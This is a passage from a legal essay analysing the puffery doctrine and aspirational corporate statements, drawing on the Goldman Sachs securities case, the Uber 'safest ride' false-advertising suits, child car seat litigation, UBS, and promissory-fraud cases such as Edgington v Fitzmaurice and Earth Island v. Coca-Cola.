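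Courts have sometimes set aside evidence that a slogan misled consumers. A jury found that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was misleading and likely to deceive a substantial number of consumers, but the Fifth Circuit held that the slogan by itself was puffery and overturned the verdict. In a 2004 case that Hoffman discusses, a pasta maker called its brand the nation's favorite. A competitor's survey showed that a substantial minority took this to mean that the brand was the top seller or at least a national brand, neither of which was true. The Eighth Circuit relied on the dictionary definition of "favorite" instead.

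Tushnet concludes that puffery is about what courts ignore rather than what consumers ignore. She thinks the doctrine should cover claims whose truth is too hard to evaluate in court, since judges are qualified to decide that. This would be a more honest basis for many of the rulings. It would also show which rulings are weaker, such as those about low prices and bright lamps, where a court could have checked the claim.

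### Whether generic statements can hold up a share price

The longest fight over vague statements to investors involved Goldman Sachs. Between 2007 and 2010 the bank told investors that "our clients' interests always come first" and that it had "extensive procedures and controls" for conflicts of interest. In April 2010 the SEC sued Goldman because it had sold a mortgage investment, Abacus, without telling buyers that a hedge fund betting against it had helped choose the mortgages. Goldman's stock fell about 13% that day. Shareholders led by Arkansas's teacher pension fund sued, and in 2012 the trial judge refused to dismiss the statements as puffery.

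The next question was whether the shareholders could sue as a class. To do so, they needed the presumption that buyers had relied on the market price, which a company can defeat by showing that its statements did not affect that price. The shareholders argued that Goldman's statements that clients came first had maintained an inflated stock price, though nobody thought they had made it jump. Under this theory, the statements prevented the fall that would have come if investors had known about the conflicts, and the drop in 2010 showed how inflated the price had been.

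In *Goldman Sachs Group v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021), the Supreme Court assumed for the purposes of the case that a statement could work this way. But Justice Barrett wrote that a statement's generic nature "often will be important evidence of a lack of price impact". Her example was a company that says "we have faith in our business model" and later reports disappointing earnings. The stock may fall, but the bad news doesn't really correct the earlier statement, so the fall is poor evidence that the statement had been keeping the price up. The Court told judges to consider how generic a statement is when deciding whether to certify a class, even though that question overlaps with materiality, which they are supposed to leave for later. It also held that the company has to persuade the judge that the statement did not affect the price.

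The trial judge certified the class again, but the Second Circuit reversed him in August 2023 because it thought the gap between Goldman's general statements and the SEC's detailed allegations was too wide. In the court's view, the proper question was what would have happened if Goldman had told the truth in similarly general terms, rather than if it had published the SEC's account of Abacus.

This comparison does not obviously favor Goldman, because a bank that said its clients' interests sometimes came second would probably alarm people. Goldman's better evidence was that its stock had not noticeably fallen when newspapers reported on its conflicts, which they did more than thirty times before the SEC sued. The shareholders answered that those reports lacked the hard detail of the SEC's complaint.

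The share price can't settle the disagreement. The 13% drop reflects the news of the conduct and the prospect of fines and lost business, all of which would have hurt Goldman even if it had never mentioned its clients' interests. The case does make it harder to sue over vague statements, even when the claims survive a motion to dismiss, because few investors have enough money at stake to sue without a class.

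### The case for the rule

Defenders of the puffery doctrine do not need to show that everyone ignores vague statements. They can argue that the alternative is worse.

Nearly every company says it cares about safety. Without the puffery doctrine, shareholders could allege that these assurances were fraudulent whenever a plant exploded or a product injured someone. Once such a suit survives a motion to dismiss, a company may settle even if it did nothing wrong, because continuing to litigate is so expensive. Boudreaux, writing for the Mises Institute in 1995, predicted that a proposal to make suits over puffery easier would expose nearly every firm in America to costly litigation.

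Hindsight makes this worse, because almost any safety culture will look weak after a fatal accident. A jury can check a claim of 95% up-time against the records, whatever has happened since, but it has no such fixed standard for "a strong safety culture". The Fourth Circuit raised a similar concern about forecasts in *Raab v. General Physics* (1993), the source of the growth prediction in Padfield's survey. It said that predictions nearly always prove wrong in hindsight, and that liability for them would make a lawsuit "almost a certainty".

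Companies might respond by saying less. In the pasta case, the Eighth Circuit feared that a survey could make an advertiser liable for a claim it never meant to make, and that this uncertainty would discourage useful advertising. If a company stops stating its values, its employees and critics can no longer hold it to those statements.

The first of these arguments is weaker than it sounds in securities fraud cases. Investors would still have to plead scienter, and an accident alone doesn't show that executives knew of the danger. Padfield also quotes two scholars who found little agreement on whether frivolous securities suits are a real problem. But consumer protection law and Section 11 generally don't require proof of intent, so the puffery defense matters more there for keeping out suits over honest mistakes.

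The worry about hindsight is harder to answer, but it applies mainly to statements that an accident seems to refute. It is weaker if the plaintiff has a memo from before the accident in which the executive who praised the safety culture called that culture a disaster.

Hoffman noticed a tension in *Raab*'s argument about silence. The court said that reasonable investors would not rely on the company's forecast, but also that the market would lose valuable information if companies stopped making forecasts. Statements of values might still be worth having for other reasons, such as their effect on employees, but that would not be a benefit to investors. None of the studies here measures how much companies would cut back on such statements.

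### Whether the rule rewards vagueness

The main argument against the doctrine is that it encourages companies to write vague pledges. A manufacturer that says "we X-ray every tire" can be sued if it doesn't, but it is safe if it says only "quality comes first". A careful lawyer will prefer the second sentence, and the public will learn less. Hoffman argues that the law has encouraged sellers to use more persuasive talk and to learn which emotional appeals work. He says judges protect sellers on the ground that puffery isn't valuable, even though sellers keep demonstrating that it is.

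The incentive clearly exists, but its size is uncertain. Hoffman cites a finding that advertisements in *Time* magazine had less than half as many words in 2000 as in 1976. Magazine advertising changed for many reasons in those years, so the drop is weak evidence of the law's effect. A better test would compare what companies wrote before and after a court changed the rule.

One reply from defenders is that the market already rewards specific statements. If investors discount vague claims, a company with a good safety record gains by publishing figures, which investors will believe partly because the company could be sued if they were false. Osovsky's results give this some support, since only concrete claims led people to move money. The argument is weaker for a company with a bad record, which would rather stay vague, and for safety practices that are hard to express in figures.

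The other reply is that punishing vague statements would not produce precise ones. A company that faces liability for "quality comes first" might say nothing about quality, since in many cases nobody can force it to say more. This is plausible if the penalty falls on every vague statement that later looks wrong. It is less plausible if the penalty covers only statements the speaker knew were misleading, because an honest company could keep making vague statements.

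Some reformers propose a middle position. Hoffman would shift the burden of proof to sellers who puff, requiring them to produce evidence, such as consumer research, that their words did not mislead people. Sellers can get this evidence more cheaply than buyers can. For companies' environmental, social and governance statements, Todd (2026) would let judges dismiss claims over hyperbole but leave juries to decide whether statements in voluntary documents, such as sustainability reports and corporate codes, are material. Judges could still rule on statements in legally required disclosures, though a general statement that a company keeps repeating might need a jury even there. Under Todd's proposal, a jury would usually decide whether the assurances in a voluntary safety framework mattered to investors.

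## "Safest" and "industry-leading": superlatives and comparisons

Judges rather than juries usually decide whether a boast about safety is puffery, and they can disagree about the same words. Between 2015 and 2017, four federal trial judges ruled on suits in which taxi and car service companies accused Uber of false advertising under the Lanham Act. Uber had called its rides the "safest" and its background checks "industry-leading". Two judges let most of the claims proceed, one let some proceed, and one dismissed the entire suit.

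### What Uber claimed

Uber promised the "safest rides on the road" on its website. It also said that it was "committed to connecting you to the safest ride" and that it set "the strictest safety standards possible" and worked to improve them every day. On its blog, Uber described a three-step screening of drivers against county, federal and multi-state records, which it called "often more rigorous than what is required to become a taxi driver".

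Nineteen California taxi companies challenged Uber's safety claims as false in *L.A. Taxi Cooperative, Inc. v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2015), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. They alleged that their own drivers gave fingerprints, which officials compared with Justice Department and FBI records going back indefinitely. Uber took no fingerprints, and its checks went back only seven years. In a later suit, Delux Cab, which ran seven taxis in San Diego, alleged that Uber's checks had an error rate of 43%, compared with 1% for fingerprint checks, according to Courthouse News.

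Uber was already softening some of its language. Around the end of October 2014, it changed "industry-leading" on one page to "constantly improving". The new phrase compares Uber with its own past instead of its rivals, so it would be harder for a rival to dispute. That December, Uber deleted a blog post's claim that its background check "leads the industry". Insurance Journal's *Judge in California Says Uber Must Face Taxi Suit over Safety Claims* (2015) reports that the district attorneys of San Francisco and Los Angeles sued Uber the same month for advertising "industry-leading standards" without using fingerprints.

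### Four rulings on nearly the same sentences

In this table, "actionable" means only that the claim could go ahead.

| Uber's words | *L.A. Taxi* (N.D. Cal. 2015) | *Greater Houston* (S.D. Tex. 2015) | *XYZ* (E.D.N.Y. 2016) | *Delux Cab* (S.D. Cal. 2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safest rides on the road" | Actionable | Puffery | Puffery | Actionable |
| "Committed to" connecting riders to the safest ride | "Committed to" gives no immunity | Puffery: too broad to verify | Puffery: cannot be true or false | "Committed to" gives no immunity |
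| "Strictest safety standards possible" | Actionable | Puffery: the specifics varied by city | Puffery: hyperbole | Actionable |
| "Background checks you can trust" | Puffery | Puffery | Puffery | Not challenged |
| "Industry-leading" checks | Actionable | Actionable beside a description of the checks | Puffery, with no separate discussion | Actionable |
| "Often more rigorous" than taxi requirements | Actionable | Actionable | Not false or misleading | Actionable |
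| $1 "Safe Rides Fee" | Claim allowed | Actionable | Not challenged | Claim allowed |
| Every Uber ride is "safer than a taxi", said to reporters | Not advertising | Actionable | Not challenged | Not advertising |

The California rulings are less firm on individual phrases than the table suggests. Judge Jon Tigar, who decided *L.A. Taxi*, said some of the statements might not be actionable, but that he only had to decide whether the plaintiffs had a claim about the statements taken together. In *Delux Cab, LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2017), Judge Cathy Bencivengo of the Southern District of California found Tigar's opinion the most persuasive of the earlier rulings and largely adopted it. She followed it so closely that she discussed Uber's phrase "already best in class", which does not appear in her own list of the statements Delux challenged. *Delux Cab* therefore supports Tigar's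 view but adds little reasoning of its own.

### Whether "safest" can be measured

Tigar thought a reasonable consumer could take Uber to mean that its rides were "statistically most likely to keep riders from harm". He cited a 2009 ruling from Colorado, in a suit against a company called Inflatable Store, that a jury could give "safest" this meaning. If "safest" means that, anyone with the right data could test the claim by comparing injuries and assaults per million rides.

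The taxi companies did not include such figures in their complaint. They alleged that they had better background checks, training and vehicle inspections, which are reasons to expect fewer injuries but do not show that there were fewer. Uber could have had weaker checks and still been safer, perhaps because its app recorded who was driving. The companies did not need the figures at this stage, because they only had to make a plausible allegation, but the omission would have mattered at trial.

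Judge Vanessa Gilmore, of the federal trial court in Houston, took the opposite view of the slogan in *Greater Hous. Transp. Co. v. Uber Techs., Inc.* (2015). As Tushnet describes the ruling, Gilmore considered "safest ride on the road" unmeasurable and the promise of the safest ride "wherever you are around the world" too vast for anyone to verify. A worldwide claim is indeed nearly impossible to prove, but it is easier to disprove than a local one, because a single city with safer taxis would be enough.

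In *XYZ Two Way Radio Service, Inc. v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2016), two New York car service companies sued over much of the same website text. Judge Frederic Block, of the federal trial court in Brooklyn, found its tone "boastful and self-congratulatory". He also pointed out that if Uber had set the strictest standards possible, it could not have improved them every day.

Block was right that nobody should take "the strictest standards possible" literally. But a reader may still believe that Uber's standards are stricter than a taxi company's, which could also be false. The puffery defense works best for a boast that implies nothing specific once readers allow for exaggeration, such as "Going the distance to put people first," which even Tigar dismissed.

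### Naming a rival and describing a procedure

Comparisons gave the plaintiffs a stronger case than superlatives did. According to Tushnet, Gilmore rejected the claim over "safest" but allowed the one over the blog post that compared Uber's checks with the requirements for taxi drivers. She considered "consistent" and "more rigorous" to be objective terms. A court can test "more rigorous than what is required to become a taxi driver" by comparing the two sets of requirements, but "safest" doesn't specify which competitors it covers or how Uber measured safety.

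Block had the same comparison before him and still dismissed the claim, partly because of the word "often". The New York companies complained that Uber did not require fingerprints, a medical clearance or a drug test, as the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission did. But Uber's checks can often be stricter even if they are weaker in New York. Uber's website also said that in New York City the commission carried out the checks and every driver needed a commission license. On those facts, Uber's drivers there went through the commission's process too. Part of the disagreement between the courts therefore came from differences between cities, and Gilmore and Block might have agreed about this sentence if they had considered the same facts.

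A company's description of a procedure can help a plaintiff if it is false, or if it is true but gives the court something to measure the boast against. The California companies took the second approach. They did not dispute that Uber searched county, federal and multi-state records going back seven years, but argued that such a search was not "industry-leading". Uber objected that they were ignoring its accurate statements and attacking only its general ones. Tigar replied that plaintiffs do not have to show that every factual statement in an advertisement is false.

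Challenges to "background checks you can trust" failed in all three cases where plaintiffs raised them, because the phrase doesn't identify what the checks involve. Challenges to "industry-leading" fared better, though the judges did not explore which industry it meant. If it meant ride-hailing apps, Uber's checks could have led the industry while falling short of what taxi companies did. But if it meant paid rides in general, taxi companies' fingerprinting is strong evidence against the claim. Uber's repeated comparisons of itself with taxis support the broader reading, because they make it hard for Uber to argue that taxis belong to another industry.

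"Industry-leading" could also mean either the best or among the best. A company that describes its checks this way could defend itself by pointing to a few respectable competitors with similar checks. That defense wouldn't work for "strictest", because one stricter competitor would disprove the claim.

Reading the whole campaign can help either side. Tigar thought the comparisons with taxis made the superlatives sound factual, and he cited a case in which Toyota had advertised that it was "obsessing over" safety. Block also insisted on reading Uber's website as a whole, but it included a page about New York licensing that the plaintiffs had left out of their complaint.

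### A fact inside a commitment

After one of its drivers struck and killed a six-year-old girl, Uber wrote that it was "committed to improving the already best in class safety and accountability" of its platform. Uber argued in *L.A. Taxi* that statements like this were aspirational and therefore could not be proved false.

Tigar accepted that readers might dismiss Uber's commitment to improving safety as puffery because they could not measure it. But the sentence also implied that Uber's safety was "already best in class," which a consumer could take as an objective claim. Adding "Uber is committed to" or "Uber works hard to" did not automatically protect the rest of the sentence, and a court still had to apply the *Newcal* test to it.

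Block held that statements built on "committed to", "aim to" and "believe deeply" cannot be true or false. He relied on an investor suit against the bank UBS, in which the Second Circuit had found that general statements with words like "aims to" were not actionable. Tigar read that case more narrowly, as decided by how general the bank's statements were rather than by their aspirational wording.

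The two judges disagree less than this suggests. Both agreed that a court can't measure a commitment, and the statements in Block's case did not include the phrase "already best in class". They differ on whether to judge a sentence by its verb or to look at each claim in it. Tigar's approach is better, because a writer can put almost any factual claim after "committed to". For example, a company that says it is "committed to maintaining our record of zero accidents" has told the public that it has had no accidents.

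But Tigar may have taken this approach too far. Unlike the "already best in class" sentence, "committed to connecting you to the safest ride on the road" states a goal when read alone, since a company can be committed to providing the safest ride before it does so. It becomes a claim about the present only when read with the nearby slogan, which said that Uber's rides were the safest.

The New York companies asked Block to reconsider, arguing that puffery should have an exception for safety. Block refused in September 2017, holding that claims about safety get the same treatment as any others. He also found it irrelevant that Uber had contradicted its own aspirations elsewhere, since a reasonable consumer could not justifiably rely on them anyway. The companies objected that the UBS case concerned securities, but Block answered that nothing suggested falsity and reliance meant different things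 in different kinds of cases. His answer does not address the difference in audience. An investor choosing among banks can consult financial statements, while someone getting into a stranger's car at night may have little to go on except what the company says about its drivers.

### Confidence, endorsements and a one-dollar fee

Gilmore's rulings on statements of opinion are hard to reconcile. Rudolph Giuliani, whose consulting firm had reviewed Uber's safety, wrote on Uber's blog that in his opinion Uber was setting the standard for its industry. Gilmore held that this was a third party's opinion and probably irrelevant to most people. Tushnet doubts that it was irrelevant, since readers might give more weight to someone with expertise in security. Yet when Uber's head of communications told reporters "we're confident" that every ride was safer than a taxi, Gilmore held that the statement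 was actionable despite its opening words, apparently because it compared Uber with taxis.

The California judges never considered whether that statement, Uber's most direct comparison, was puffery. They held that answers to reporters' questions, published in independent news articles about whether Uber was safe, were protected speech and not advertising under the Lanham Act. In Texas, Gilmore held that they were advertising because Uber's communications staff had used the press to deliver a coordinated message, so the comparison was actionable there.

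Uber also added a $1 "Safe Rides Fee" to many fares, which it said supported its efforts "to ensure the safest possible platform", including an industry-leading background check. Gilmore held that this statement was actionable, although "safest possible" is as much a superlative as "safest ride on the road", which she had called puffery. Her reason was that Uber had named a sum of money and said what it was for. Customers could believe that Uber was spending their dollar on safety improvements, and its accounts would show whether it was. The sum served much the same purpose as the smoke ball company's bank deposit in *Carlill*.

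Uber argued that the statement could not be advertising because customers received the link to it after their ride. Tigar and Bencivengo answered that Uber depended on repeat customers, who might read it and choose Uber again. Gilmore noted that anyone could also find the page before a ride.

### How the suits ended

Uber won *XYZ* outright. In Texas, Gilmore also refused to grant Uber summary judgment, which would have ended the case on the evidence without a trial. The taxi companies' expert, a former deputy director of the Department of Homeland Security, said that checks without fingerprints were inherently inferior. The companies also had a report from the city of Houston suggesting that Uber's checks missed records in several states. The companies in *L.A. Taxi* dropped their suit in April 2017, the same week Bencivengo ruled for Delux.

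Uber settled other suits over its safety claims in 2016. In February, Courthouse News reports, it settled two class actions for $28.5 million after being accused of misleading consumers, and agreed to stop using the term "safety fee". In April it agreed to pay $25 million to settle the suit over background checks in San Francisco and Los Angeles. These settlements show that the legal claims had some value, but they do not establish whether "industry-leading" was false.

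Taxi drivers in another California case got past the question of puffery but still lost. They wanted to represent a class of 4,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Beats False Advertising Suit From California Taxi Drivers* (2021). A state appeals court ruled against them in January 2021 because they could not show that Uber's advertising, as opposed to its service, had taken their customers. Tushnet's *Uber avoids taxi suit because of causation problems* reports evidence that fewer than 2.5% of Uber's users would have seen the statements about safety. People also had many other reasons to prefer Uber, such as paying through the app and knowing when a car would arrive.

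The drivers asked the court to presume that they had been harmed. Courts sometimes do so when an advertisement compares two products directly, on the theory that the advertiser's gain is the competitor's loss, and Bencivengo had discussed this presumption in *Delux Cab*. The appeals court refused because "safest" and "industry-leading" did not single out taxis, and because Uber competed with many other ways of getting around. Even a superlative specific enough to sue over is a claim to be better than everyone, so no single competitor can easily show what it lost. Tushnet sees this as a reason to let regulators act against false advertising that does a little harm to everyone in a market.

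### The safest product and the highest standards

Buyers can show a loss more easily, because they can say they paid extra for safety they did not get. Two buyers of child car seats made this argument in New York in 2026, and the courts reached opposite results within three weeks.

Sarah ElSayed sued Columbus Trading Partners after it recalled its Aton G infant seat, whose harness anchor pins tended to break. The company had advertised a "higher standard of safety" and engineering from Germany, where it said safety standards were "among the highest in the world". The case went to Judge Block, who had decided *XYZ*. Tushnet (2026) recounts in *"higher standard of safety" is puffery even as to child car seats* that Block had no doubt the seat was defective, since the company had told parents to inspect the pins before every use. But he held in April that the advertising was too vague to be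 actionable.

Block acknowledged that judges had disagreed about Uber. He distinguished the present case by saying that claiming to offer the safest product differs meaningfully from claiming to set the highest standards. He wrote that standards in the abstract are "necessarily aspirational" because they describe a policy or plan rather than the actual product.

A factory can have the strictest inspection rules in its industry and still ship a seat with a broken pin, so the defect does not prove that the rules were lax. To disprove a company's claim to have the strictest rules, a buyer has to compare them with its competitors' rules. The need for that comparison does not make the claim too vague to test. A rule that a company has already adopted is also a present fact, not an aspiration. Tigar had cited a 2013 Connecticut ruling that treated a claim to have implemented "the most stringent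 safety standards" as a statement of fact.

The word "standard" is also ambiguous. It can mean a rule or a level of quality, and a parent who reads that a seat "marries the highest standard of safety with a focus on child comfort" will probably take it to mean that the seat is very safe. On that reading, the company was describing its product. Tushnet makes a similar complaint, remarking sarcastically that requiring consumers to read like lawyers "always goes well". The distinction also doesn't explain the whole ruling, because Block dismissed the claim over the company's statement that the seat offered "maximum" safety, which does describe the product.

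The better test of Block's distinction is a Manhattan decision issued eighteen days earlier under the same state's consumer protection law. Nuna had recalled more than 600,000 Rava car seats because crumbs and dust could stop the harness from clamping properly. In *Ricardo Moncada v. Nuna Baby Essentials, Inc.* (2026), Judge P. Kevin Castel held that Nuna's description of the seat as a "reliable anchor" with "unwavering security" was puffery. But he allowed a claim over its statements that the seat "exceeds American safety standards" and that its testing went beyond what was required.

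This claim did not fail, which suggests that statements about standards are not necessarily aspirational. Nuna argued more narrowly that it had not identified any particular standard. It cited a case in which a court found a seller's promise that its pearls met "the strictest standards" too vague. That phrase did not point to any particular standards, but Castel thought a parent could plausibly understand "American safety standards" to mean the ones required by law, even though Nuna had not cited a statute or regulation.

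The difference between the two car seat cases is therefore better explained by what each company compared itself with. "Exceeds American safety standards" has a fixed reference point, while "higher standard of safety" doesn't specify what the standard is higher than. The reference to Germany comes closest to specifying this, but it describes the country's standards, which could be among the highest in the world whether or not the seat was any good.

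Even a specific comparison can be hard to prove false. Nuna's harness could have passed every required test and still jammed on crumbs if none of the tests involved crumbs. *Judge Dismisses False Advertising Claims In Car Seat Suit, Allows Omission Claims* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a federal judge in California held that a car seat maker's recall and redesign did not support a claim that it had affirmatively misrepresented its seats' safety, but let the buyers continue with a claim about what the company had left out.

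## "We aim to" and "we are committed to": statements of aspiration

Judge Block called safety standards "necessarily aspirational", borrowing a defense that companies use most often against investors. An *aspirational statement* describes what a company aims to do, strives to do or is committed to doing, rather than what it does. Suppose a ferry company writes, "We aim to bring every passenger home safely." If one of its ferries sinks, the sentence may still be true, because the company may have had that aim all along.

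Read literally, "We aim to run safe ferries" does not claim that the ferries are safe now or guarantee that they ever will be. It differs from a boast about the present ("Our ferries are the safest afloat"), a forecast ("We expect fewer accidents next year"), and a promise ("We will carry a life jacket for every passenger"). Securities law has a safe harbor for many forecasts, and a passenger whose ticket includes the promise might be able to sue just because the company broke it.

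### What investors have sued over

The leading case on the word "aims" is the Second Circuit's *City of Pontiac v. UBS AG* (2014). UBS, a Swiss bank, offered new shares in June 2008. Investors alleged that its offering documents claimed high ethical standards and compliance with all applicable laws while its bankers were traveling to the United States to advise American clients illegally. In February 2009 the bank admitted conspiring to defraud the US tax authorities and paid a $780 million fine.

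In the investors' suit against UBS, the court held that general statements about integrity and compliance are puffery. It found this "particularly true" of UBS's statements because they were "explicitly aspirational", with words like "aims to", "wants to" and "should". The statements were puffery because they were general, and the aspirational wording only reinforced that conclusion. The investors' Section 11 claims also failed because Section 11 requires misstatements to be material, even though it does not require scienter.

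UBS had also told investors that it avoided "undue concentrations" of risk. According to the complaint, it was meanwhile accumulating $100 billion of mortgage-related assets, which it later wrote down by $48 billion. The Second Circuit held that the statement was too open-ended to guarantee that UBS would not build up such a portfolio, and noted that the bank had never claimed to have specific limits on these assets. But the court added in a footnote that the same words might support a fraud claim if UBS had not diversified its risks at all, or had followed an entirely different policy without disclosing it.

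In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), the Ninth Circuit considered whether Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics had misled investors about how the company's leaders behaved. Mark Hurd, the chief executive, had promoted the code to employees. He resigned in 2010 after the company concluded that he had submitted inaccurate expense reports to hide a close personal relationship with a contractor. The court called such a code "inherently aspirational" because it sets out how people ought to act and does not imply that they always do. It added that securities rules make a code practically compulsory, so it would be odd to hold a company liable for having one whenever somebody broke it.

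That second reason does not apply to a document that a company publishes voluntarily. The first reason does, but only against investors who read a rule as a statement that everyone obeys it. It would not protect a company that published a code it had already decided not to enforce.

In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), the Second Circuit extended the same treatment to statements that weren't about aims. Cigna, a health insurer, had written in its annual reports that it had established policies and procedures to comply with the rules for Medicare, the federal health program for older people. In January 2016, regulators barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers because of serious compliance failures. The court held that the statements were too generic to rely on. Cigna had surrounded them with warnings about the many complicated regulations it faced, which the judges thought suggested caution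 rather than confidence.

Some trial judges have rejected defendants' frequent claim that these rulings cover anything a company has said about its values. After the UBS decision, Goldman Sachs asked Judge Paul Crotty to reconsider his refusal to dismiss the suit over its conflicts of interest, and he declined. Steptoe's *Three New Second Circuit Opinions on Puffery Do Not Merit Reconsideration* reports that he read the UBS case, in which the bank had said it "strove to comply", as one about statements that were "too open-ended, indefinite, or subjective" in their circumstances. The jeweler Signet later argued that *Cigna* required the court to dismiss claims over its codes of conduct and ethics, including their statements about protection from harassment. Judge Colleen McMahon refused. Pomerantz, a law firm that represents investors, reports in *Statements About Corporate Legal and Regulatory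 Compliance Can Constitute Securities Fraud* that she held *Cigna* "did not purport to change the well-established law regarding materiality".

### Whether an aim can be false

Companies often make the more ambitious argument that an aim cannot be false. A statement is false if it misdescribes something, but "we aim to bring every passenger home safely" expresses a hope rather than describing the ferries, the crew or the accident record, so no accident can contradict it. A court could ask whether the company really had that hope, but it has no way to measure commitment.

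A trial judge in Washington, D.C., accepted this argument in a suit against Coca-Cola over its environmental goals. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Coca-Cola Must Once Again Face Sustainable Lawsuit* quotes the passage in which he wrote that nobody could expect judges to find out whether Coca-Cola was "actually committed" to goals such as a "world without waste". Judge Block had said much the same about Uber's commitments in *XYZ*.

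The English Court of Appeal answered the argument more than a century earlier, in *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885). The directors of a struggling company had issued a circular inviting people to lend it money, which they said would be used to complete work on the company's buildings, buy horses and vans, and develop its supply of fish. The company actually needed the money to pay its debts. When a lender sued for deceit, the directors replied that they had only stated an intention, and that failing to carry out an intention does not amount to deceit.

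Lord Justice Cotton agreed that the directors had stated an intention, but held that this was "nevertheless a statement of fact". Lord Justice Bowen, who later sat in *Carlill*, wrote that what a man is thinking is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", though very difficult to prove. The directors seem to have been honestly optimistic about the company, since they had lent it their own money. This did not help them, because the lender complained about what they wanted the money for, not how well they thought the business would do.

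On this reasoning, "we aim to" states a present intention, and the statement is false if the company has no such intention. American courts similarly hold that a promise implies an intention to keep it, so a person who promises without that intention misrepresents a fact. A statement of aim is an even clearer example because it expresses the intention outright.

Under *Edgington*, a stated aim can be false, but it may still be too vague to matter. The circular in that case said the loan would pay for horses and vans, and Bowen thought the purpose of a loan was the first thing any lender would ask about. "We aim to act with integrity" also reports an intention, but it rules out so little that an investor learns almost nothing from it, even if it is sincere. This is why UBS's investors lost even though they alleged that the bank's statements were knowingly false. A plaintiff suing over an aim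 has to show both that the company did not hold it and that it was specific enough to matter.

A stated aim can also mislead people about what a company is doing now. Coca-Cola's goals included making all its packaging recyclable by 2025 and using at least 50% recycled material in it by 2030. Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, alleged that the company had taken no serious steps towards its goals and did not intend to. The D.C. Court of Appeals reversed the dismissal of the group's lawsuit in *Earth Island Institute v. The Coca-Cola Company* (2024). It held that even an aspirational statement can lead reasonable consumers to believe that a company is taking steps that could achieve the aim, or at least intends to.

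The judges compared Coca-Cola, as Earth Island portrayed it, with an obese husband who assures his wife that he will do what it takes to lose weight. He sincerely hopes to lose it but never intends to change his diet or exercise habits, so his wife has reason to feel misled. The comparison also shows the weakness of the argument that an aim cannot be false, which treats an aim as only a hope and ignores the implied intention to act.

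The D.C. Court of Appeals did not decide whether Coca-Cola had misled anyone. It also applied a consumer protection statute that covers any statement with a tendency to mislead and, for claims like these, does not require proof of intent to deceive. An investor suing for securities fraud could use the court's reasoning but would still face the stricter view of vague statements in the UBS case.

### Proving that a company did not mean it

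A broken promise doesn't prove that the person who made it was insincere. In a California case excerpted by Alexi, the plaintiffs could show that someone had said a credit sequence would be fixed and that it never was. The court found no evidence that this was fraud rather than a negligent failure to correct a mistake. It quoted the state's rule that a plaintiff needs "something more than nonperformance".

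The law professors Ayres and Klass, in *New Rules for Promissory Fraud* (2006), list what that something might be. Most of the article proposes reforms, but the list describes evidence that courts commonly find useful:

- The defendant abandoned the promise soon after making it, or did so although circumstances had not changed.
- It made no preparations or attempts to perform.
- It knew when it spoke that it would be unable or unwilling to perform.
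- It had broken similar promises without an excuse or explanation.
- It engaged in other deceptions that suggest a scheme.

In 2020, a federal judge in New York held that an insurer's statement about its preferred shares was actionable, Mondaq reports. The insurer had said the shares "will continue to be listed" on the New York Stock Exchange after a merger, then removed them two months later. The judge reasoned that the insurer could have known its reasons for the removal when it made the statement, and that this and the short interval "strongly suggest[ed]" it had known the statement was false.

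Safety aims rarely produce such clear evidence, because a listing either continues or ends, while a company can claim to be pursuing "a strong safety culture" for decades without anyone being able to tell whether it has stopped. Evidence of motive usually favors the company too. If a promisor expected to benefit from performing, Ayres and Klass take that as strong evidence that it meant to perform, and almost every company would prefer fewer accidents. A plaintiff therefore has to show that the company wanted safety but had decided not to do what its stated aim required.

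It can also be unclear whose intention counts. Ayres and Klass point out that an agent who makes a promise for somebody else can be mistaken about that person's intention. A company's communications staff might write in good faith that it aims to replace its old boilers, while the managers responsible for the boilers have never considered it. The statement is then untrue, but the people who wrote it did not lie. Their good faith could defeat a securities fraud claim but not one under consumer protection law.

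The lender in *Edgington* proved his case with evidence that the directors had discussed the company's debts at board meetings, and with damaging admissions they made under cross-examination. American investors suing for securities fraud usually have to plead what the directors intended before they can see board minutes or question anyone who attended the meetings.

### Aims that a company drops, neglects or misses

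If the ferry company wrote in its annual report, "We aim to fit sprinklers on every ferry by 2030," a court might well find the statement material because it specifies a device, a fleet and a date. The parties would then argue about whether the company meant it.

If the board cancels the project in March and the company repeats the sentence in April, the plaintiff has a good case, because the company no longer intends what it says it intends and the board's minutes show it. The cancellation also resembles the undisclosed policy that the judges in the UBS case said might support a claim.

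The case is harder if the company cancels the project and says nothing. The sentence in the old report was true when the company published it, so the plaintiff has to argue that the company had a duty to update it, which courts recognize only sometimes. Simpson Thacher's *Southern District of New York Fiscal Strategy Related Statements Are Not Misleading* (2016) describes a suit against China Gerui, which had told investors about its fiscal strategy and then allegedly bought a collection of Chinese porcelain. The court acknowledged that a duty to update may exist when a later event makes a reasonable statement misleading, but found none because China Gerui had not hyped one strategy to the exclusion of others. A New York state judge held in 2020 that companies have no duty to update vague statements of optimism, as Commercial Division Blog's *Puffery Not Actionable Under Securities Laws*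 (2020) reports. The sprinkler pledge is more definite than those statements, but a plaintiff would still do better to find a speech or filing from after March in which the company repeated it.

Now suppose the board neither cancels the project nor funds it. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Promissory Fraud*, a law firm's note on a 2013 Delaware decision, explains that a court might infer a lie if the promisor lacked the means to keep the promise and had no reasonable expectation of getting them. An empty budget four years before the deadline is weak evidence of this, since the company may plan to pay later. If refitting the fleet takes three years and the project is still unfunded in 2028, the inference is much stronger.

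The question is harder when a company budgets only a token amount for its aim, and the answer may depend on who is suing. The D.C. Court of Appeals conceded that Coca-Cola's recycling programs were "surely not nothing", but it let Earth Island argue that they were too small to count. Investors could have more trouble making that argument, because the footnote in the UBS case gave the example of a bank that did not diversify its risks at all. A company that had fitted sprinklers on one ferry could argue that it had done something. Neither court said how much effort an aim implies.

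Finally, the company might spend the money, book the shipyards and still have fitted only 60% of its ferries by 2030. It would still have described its aim accurately, even though it missed it. The D.C. Court of Appeals said that failing to hit a stated goal could not by itself support a misrepresentation claim. In *Edelman v. Buchanan* (1996), a New York appeals court likewise rejected a fraud claim based on assurances about installing a road, completing a development and providing snow removal. These decisions seem right, because if every missed target were a misrepresentation, companies would announce only targets they were sure to meet.

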